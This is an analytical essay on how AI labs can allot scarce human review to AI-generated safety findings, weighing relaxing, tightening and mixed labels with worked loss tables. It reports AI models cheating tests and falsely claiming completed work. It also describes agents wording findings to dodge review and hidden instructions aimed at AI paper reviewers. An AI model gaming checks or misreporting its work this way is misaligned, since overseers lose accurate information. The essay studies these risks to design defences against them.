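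The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a related provision, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) indicates that the company planned to revise its rules, so this provision may no longer be in force.

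OpenAI's provision rests on the claim that weakening a safeguard adds little harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it does not require any risk to fall. The biology filter example shows how much this depends on what attackers can do with a rival's model. Removing the filter lowered total harm when attackers could cause 3 of the 4 units of misuse harm using an unfiltered rival. If the rival's model is less capable and they can cause only 2, the total is 11 with or without the filter. If they can cause only 1, removing the filter raises the total from 10 to 11.

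OpenAI would therefore need to show that the rival's model gives attackers the same dangerous help, and that they can use it in practice. A general ranking of the two models would not be enough, because a model may be better at most tasks and worse at the dangerous one. OpenAI would also need to know whether the rival's release is permanent. The rival cannot recall a model that people can download, but if it runs the model on its own servers, it might add safeguards the following week.

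Small adjustments can also build on each other. If OpenAI loosens a safeguard because a rival did, the rival can cite OpenAI's change when it loosens the next one. Each company could honestly find that its step added little to the existing risk, while the total kept rising. The companies would see this rise if they measured every step against the level of risk before the first release as well as against the present level.

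Both companies could also look for a risk-superior option by making a conditional offer, such as to pause once named rivals accept the same terms and outsiders can verify the pause. If the rivals accept, fewer careless organizations could take over the work, and the argument for continuing is much weaker.

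## Choosing how much review a mixed finding gets

When AI agents produce more findings than reviewers can check, a company has to decide where to put findings that support mixed changes in the review queue. It could put them with findings that support relaxing precautions, leave them with those that support tightening precautions, or ignore the labels and rank findings some other way. The best choice depends on how well the label predicts the harm from an unchecked mistake.

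### The case for checking relaxations first

Suppose acting on a mistaken relaxing finding does 10 units of harm on average, and acting on a mistaken tightening finding does 1. If both kinds are wrong equally often, checking a relaxing finding prevents ten times as much harm as checking a tightening one. Checking a tightening finding would prevent more harm only if tightening findings were wrong more than ten times as often. The review-hours example had a similar asymmetry, which is why moving hours off a hazard required a finding at least 63 percent likely to be true.

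Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think that mistakes in AI-written research will get past ordinary checks. Some of these mistakes are faults in single results. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29 percent of samples that it had finished. Most research tasks are not impossible, so these rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work.

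People can also make mistakes when they combine sound results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at 50 percent and each paper halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, and a wrong theory would make the papers look reassuring whether or not the model was scheming, the probability of scheming is about 9 percent. Rerunning the experiments would not reveal this, because every experiment may be correct.

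Later experiments usually expose such errors in physics, but in alignment a company might deploy a dangerous model before the error is found, and Navaie argues that some of the resulting harm would be irreversible.

Developers also have a financial reason to welcome findings that relax precautions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, so a finding that it doesn't improve safety would be worth a lot of money. Suppose agents test 40 safeguards that all work, using tests with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. About eight safeguards will appear to do nothing, and a company looking for savings could drop all eight in good faith. The opposite mistake is more likely to be corrected, since a company that pays for a useless precaution has a reason to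 look at it again.

Finally, a simple label is quick to apply. If it takes two minutes to decide whether a finding relaxes a precaution, one person can label 200 findings in a day.

### Where the label fails

The worry about false assurance does not quite support a rule that sets the level of review by whether a finding relaxes or tightens precautions. For example, an agent might report that a new safeguard works very well. Adding the safeguard sounds like tightening, so the finding would get only ordinary checking. But if the company then releases a more capable model because it trusts the safeguard, a mistake in that finding could be as dangerous as wrongly removing a filter.

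Navaie's own scheme avoids this problem by sorting claims into four tiers according to how people will use them. Exploratory ideas need little more than clear labelling. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure needs independent replication or a serious attempt to break it, and a claim that justifies deployment needs the full set of checks. A new safeguard therefore gets strict review even though it adds protection. Navaie also scrutinizes one kind of restriction, withholding research materials as too dangerous to publish. A committee must sign a written justification and set a date to reconsider it, because "too dangerous" could become a cover for secrecy.

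A second difficulty is that a rule with only two categories misclassifies mixed changes. Reviewers who count every added safeguard as tightening will approve cases like the infant-seat rule with little scrutiny, but if they count every mixed finding as relaxing, almost everything may end up in the priority queue.

A tightening finding that gets only ordinary checking may get no independent check at all. In a pilot study, Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. The sample was small and only one person classified the papers, so the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

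Mistaken tightening is also harder to correct than the rule implies if nobody notices the mistake. A clinician who gets a refusal may stop using the assistant. The company then receives fewer complaints, and the filter appears to be working.

#### Authors who choose the label

An author who chooses the label also chooses how much checking the work gets. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, which draws on 230 publications and institutional records, describes the same problem in scholarly publishing. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, and experiments show that changing a paper's presentation can shift a reviewer's judgement even when the evidence is no better. The survey found less direct evidence about how authors adapt after a journal or conference introduces a new control.

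An AI agent could learn to avoid the relaxing label without intending to deceive anyone. If its training rewards findings that people accept, and reviewers reject relaxing findings more often because they check them more closely, training will favour wording that sounds like tightening. For example, the agent might write "replace the filter with targeted monitoring" instead of "remove the filter".

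Authors can also hide a relaxation by bundling it with improvements, or by splitting it into steps too small to attract attention. A useful unit of review is the contribution as Bodkin and colleagues define it, by its purpose and effect, however many code changes or agent runs it took. Twenty small edits that together disable a filter would then count as one change. Bodkin and colleagues hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable for the whole contribution. When a bundle contains unrelated changes, a reviewer should assess them separately, as under the nuclear rules, so that a bad change isn't approved because it was bundled with a good one.

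### Four rules for the same 200 findings

A company could use its scarce checks in at least four ways:

- Check relaxing findings first, and spend whatever is left on the others.
- Treat mixed findings as relaxing, and give both the same priority.
- Rank findings by their stakes, their uncertainty and how hard a mistake would be to reverse.
- Keep the priority for relaxing findings but add random checks of tightening ones.

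A hypothetical batch of 200 findings shows how the rules differ. The company can check 40 of them, and checking a finding removes all of its expected loss, which is the chance that the finding is wrong multiplied by the harm from acting on it.

| Findings | Number | Expected loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxing | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Mixed | 50 | 1.2 | 60 |
| Labelled tightening, small side effects | 110 | 0.2 | 22 |
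| Labelled tightening, large side effects | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| All | 200 | | 172 |

The last ten findings are labeled as tightening, but the changes they support are mixed. They make up 5 percent of the batch but 17 percent of the expected loss. A reviewer who sees only the labels can't distinguish them from the other 110 findings labeled as tightening.

| How the company uses its 40 checks | Loss averted |
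|---|---|
| 40 at random from the whole batch | 34.4 |
| 40 at random from the relaxing and mixed findings | 60.0 |
| All 30 relaxing, then 10 at random from those labelled tightening | 64.3 |
| All 30 relaxing, then 10 at random from all the others | 66.6 |
| All 30 relaxing, then 10 mixed | 72.0 |
| The 40 with the highest true stakes | 90.0 |

For example, checking all the relaxing findings averts an expected loss of 60. The other 170 findings have an average expected loss of 112 / 170, or about 0.66, so checking ten of them at random averts about 6.6 more.

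Checking relaxing findings first does nearly twice as well as checking at random, so the label is useful here even though it misses the ten worst findings. Treating mixed findings as relaxing does slightly worse, because some checks go to mixed findings while more dangerous relaxing ones go unchecked. The company does better if it keeps mixed findings separate and checks them after the relaxing ones. That order would be wrong if the average mixed finding had a larger expected loss than the average relaxing one.

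#### How good the ranking has to be

Ranking by stakes averts the most loss, but only if somebody knows the stakes. Suppose the estimates for a batch are either right, with probability p, or no better than chance. Ranking then averts 90p + 34.4(1 − p) on average. It beats the 66.6 from checking relaxing findings first only if

p > (66.6 − 34.4) / (90 − 34.4) ≈ 58 percent.

Against the better version of the direction rule, which averts 72, p has to be above 68 percent.

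The estimates also take time. If a full check takes ten hours and a careful estimate of stakes takes half an hour, estimating stakes for all 200 findings takes 100 hours, as long as ten full checks. The remaining 30 checks avert 70 even if every estimate is right, slightly less than the direction rule averts when it checks mixed findings second. A company can save time by first asking one quick question about every finding, such as whether a mistake could do anyone severe or permanent harm, and carefully estimating stakes only where the answer is yes or unclear.

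Having an AI agent do the ranking would take people less work, but it brings back the original problem. Bowkis and colleagues consider letting an agent choose a small set of key papers for people to examine. They note that people would then avoid the difficulty of combining many papers, but would have to trust the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

#### What random checks are worth

Checking ten random tightening findings instead of ten mixed findings averts 7.7 fewer units of loss, but it gives the company about a 60 percent chance of discovering at least one of the ten harmful findings with a tightening label. Without those checks, the company might go on believing that tightening findings are safe to leave unchecked.

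Random checks also discourage false labels. Navaie recommends choosing some claims at random for independent verification, so that a laboratory can't avoid checks by placing its strongest claims in a lower tier. In this batch, an author who labels a relaxing finding as tightening would face a 1 in 12 chance of a check instead of a certain one. If a check delays the author by a day, the penalty for being caught has to be equivalent to more than 11 days of delay to make false labelling worse for the author than honest labelling. For an AI agent, a suitable penalty might be to have people recheck everything it has labelled.

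False labels can make review less effective. If ten of the 30 relaxing findings are mislabeled as tightening, checking the findings labeled relaxing first and the others at random averts 54.7 instead of 66.6.

A company that ranks findings by stakes also needs some random checks to test the ranking. If it picks 35 by rank and five at random, it averts about 83 instead of 90 when the ranking is right. But if reviewers keep finding mistakes in the random five as serious as those in the top 35, the ranking isn't working.

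These totals assume that a check removes the whole expected loss, but some errors are harder to catch than others. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors in mixed findings but only half of those in relaxing ones, a check on a mixed finding averts 1.08 units and a check on a relaxing one averts 1.0. The company should then check the mixed findings first and try to find better reviewers for the relaxing ones.

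### A procedure that does not depend on one label

A workable procedure can use a finding's label, "relaxes" or "tightens", as a first guess about how much review it needs, but not as the only basis for deciding. The company first writes down every risk that the proposed change would raise or lower by more than a minimum amount set in advance. This statement should also give the baseline, the people affected, how users and attackers are expected to respond, and which other safeguards were in place during the study. If the company would use the finding to justify releasing a model, the statement should include the release as part of the proposed change.

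#### Who sets the label

The author can draft this statement, but someone else should set the label, and that person should reach a judgement before seeing the author's suggestion. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for journals. Human reviewers know that a manuscript has passed an AI screen but not what the AI concluded, because an earlier verdict tends to anchor later ones. Only the editor sees both the AI's conclusions and the human reviews.

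The labeller should normally be a person. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI and experts judged the same comments on scientific papers. Of 41 correct comments that the AI wrongly rejected, 29 came from human reviewers. Of 13 incorrect comments that it wrongly accepted, ten came from AI reviewers. The AI demanded literal precision from people but was more lenient with other AI systems. An AI labeller might likewise trust an AI author too much.

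For the most serious findings, the labeller should come from outside the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. This one claimed that a model was unable to scheme. The reviewers found important gaps, which they attributed more to the state of the field than to the company. They expect outside review to counter confirmation bias and conflicts of interest, but warn that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases.

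If the author and the labeller disagree about whether a risk rises, the finding should count as mixed until somebody resolves the disagreement. Appeals could follow Navaie's procedure for withheld research materials, in which a new committee hears the case and at least half its members took no part in the first decision.

#### Which findings to check

The company can then set priorities with a rough formula:

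expected loss = p × (h × t + K)

Here p is the chance that the finding is wrong, h is the harm per month from acting on it, t is the number of months until somebody notices and reverses the change, and K is any further harm that reversal can't undo.

Suppose two findings would each cause 1 unit of harm a month if they were wrong, none of it permanent. The first is 30 percent likely to be wrong, but users would notice within two months, so its expected loss is 0.6 units. The second is 10 percent likely to be wrong, but nobody would notice for a year, so its expected loss is 1.2 units and it should get the check. Mistaken precautions, like the second finding, often go unnoticed for a long time, because the people they harm may never report the harm.

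When K could be catastrophic and nobody can estimate it, the formula gives false precision, so the finding should go to the top of the queue whatever its label. Because sound findings can share a faulty assumption, reviewers should also periodically examine together the findings that support the same decision.

#### Staged adoption and a date for looking again

A change that passes review should start small. Before it begins, the company should write down what it will measure and which results would make it stop. It should also keep the old safeguard working so it can reverse the change. Starting small also helps with changes that tighten precautions. For example, a new filter can run on a small share of conversations while people count the harmless questions it refuses.

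The company also needs to set a date for re-examination and name the person responsible. Events such as a new model, an incident or a rival's release should bring the date forward. Without a date, a temporary exemption or a precaution that no longer does any good can easily become permanent.

### The biology filter, step by step

Suppose an AI agent reports that the biology filter blocks requests from many clinicians and proposes removing it. The agent labels the proposal "tightening" because it would improve patient safety. Its statement describes the harm to clinicians in detail and mentions misuse in one sentence.

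A labeller who has not seen the agent's label lists both risks and calls the change mixed, since removal would help clinicians but make misuse easier. The agent's count of refusals is probably right, and anyone can confirm it by running the same questions through the filter. But the proposal still gets one of the scarce checks, because a mistake about misuse could contribute to deaths, which are irreversible, and the evidence about misuse is weak.

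The reviewer should use that check to test the misuse estimate. Taking ten hours to confirm the number of refusals would make the finding more certain without making the decision much safer. The reviewer also asks for alternatives, and the agent proposes the exemption for verified medical staff. The label for this version depends on whether attackers can steal or fake accounts, so the labeller keeps it marked as mixed for now.

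For the first three months, the company exempts only 200 verified clinicians from the filter, and only for questions about recognising and treating infections. It records how many refusals the clinicians still get, how many applicants from small clinics fail the identity check, and whether anyone misuses an account.

This trial can measure refusals quite well, but it provides little evidence about rare misuse. If a fraction p of accounts were misused and the company could detect every case, the chance of finding none among the 200 accounts would be (1 − p)^200. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 1.5 percent, so finding none would be compatible with a misuse rate of 1 percent. If the company later exempted 20,000 users, that rate would mean 200 misused accounts.

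The company therefore needs a different test for misuse. It could hire people to try to obtain verified accounts with false papers, then see how much dangerous information they can extract. It should decide beforehand that a confirmed case of serious misuse suspends the exemption. Suspension would prevent further harm, but it couldn't take back answers an attacker had already read, so the trial starts with the less dangerous questions.

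Waiting also causes harm. The full exemption would spare clinicians and their patients 1.5 units of harm a year, so a three-month trial with very few users fails to prevent almost 0.4 units. That is reasonable if the trial and the attack tests have a fair chance of preventing a much larger loss, but repeating the trial indefinitely would be hard to justify. The company sets a date six months away to decide whether to extend, narrow or end the exemption.

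### Signs that the procedure is failing

A procedure can look orderly on paper while its checks achieve little, so the company should watch for evidence of this:

- The share of findings labelled tightening rises soon after the rule begins, although the agents are studying the same questions as before. Authors may be wording their proposals to avoid review.
- Random checks of low-priority findings turn up errors as serious as those in high-priority ones.
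- The independent labeller almost never disagrees with the author. Perhaps the authors are very good at labelling, but the labeller may also be copying them.
- Re-examination dates pass without a decision, or nobody ever reverses a change.
- The number of findings grows much faster than the hours of review, while the approval rate stays the same.
- People who approved a change can't explain it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to test the last of these. In a *comprehension audit*, which resembles a thesis defence, independent auditors select a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. The team must thoroughly understand how the work was designed and what the code does, but it doesn't have to explain the model's inner workings beyond what the field generally knows. If the team fails, development of that work stops until the problem is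 fixed, and repeated failures can suspend a unit's authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully if they know they may have to explain their work, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking.

Chan and colleagues propose two other tests. The first is to examine defects that reached use, including how serious they were, how long they took to discover and how much review they had received. This is good evidence, but it arrives late, possibly too late if the harm is irreversible. The second is to direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the usual oversight catches it. A company could adapt this by planting findings with known errors and misleading labels. If reviewers catch most of the planted findings labelled as relaxing precautions but few of those labelled as tightening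 them, the label is making them careless.

No single sign proves failure. For example, the share of tightening findings could rise because the agents have found better safeguards. Independently checking a few dozen labels from before and after the rise should show whether that is the reason.

### What laboratories have published

OpenAI has published several rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, but none appears to cover how much checking an AI-generated finding should get. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its requirements mainly on what a model can do. A model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee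 oversees the decisions. The proposed procedure could use a similar chain of authority for individual research findings.

The closest match is the provision, possibly no longer in force, that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival's release. Like a direction-based rule, it places extra conditions on a possible relaxation, but it covers only changes prompted by a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when it appeared.

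OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* arranges precautions by stage. Models stay in closed test environments during research. Alignment tests and close monitoring apply when staff use them, and protections against misuse at scale apply when the public does. This resembles staged adoption, except that a model, rather than a change to a safeguard, moves through the stages.

OpenAI has also proposed a general principle for relaxing limits. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report from November 2026, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that limits on how much smarter than people AI may become "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases". The company wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new threshold. Because this puts the burden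 of proof on whoever wants to relax a limit, findings that raise confidence in safety measures are especially important to check. Under a direction-based rule, many of those findings would count as tightening and get only ordinary checking.

These documents contain no rule for reviewing mixed findings, and they don't show what Anthropic or Google DeepMind require. Bodkin and colleagues identify a related gap. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI now does, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.
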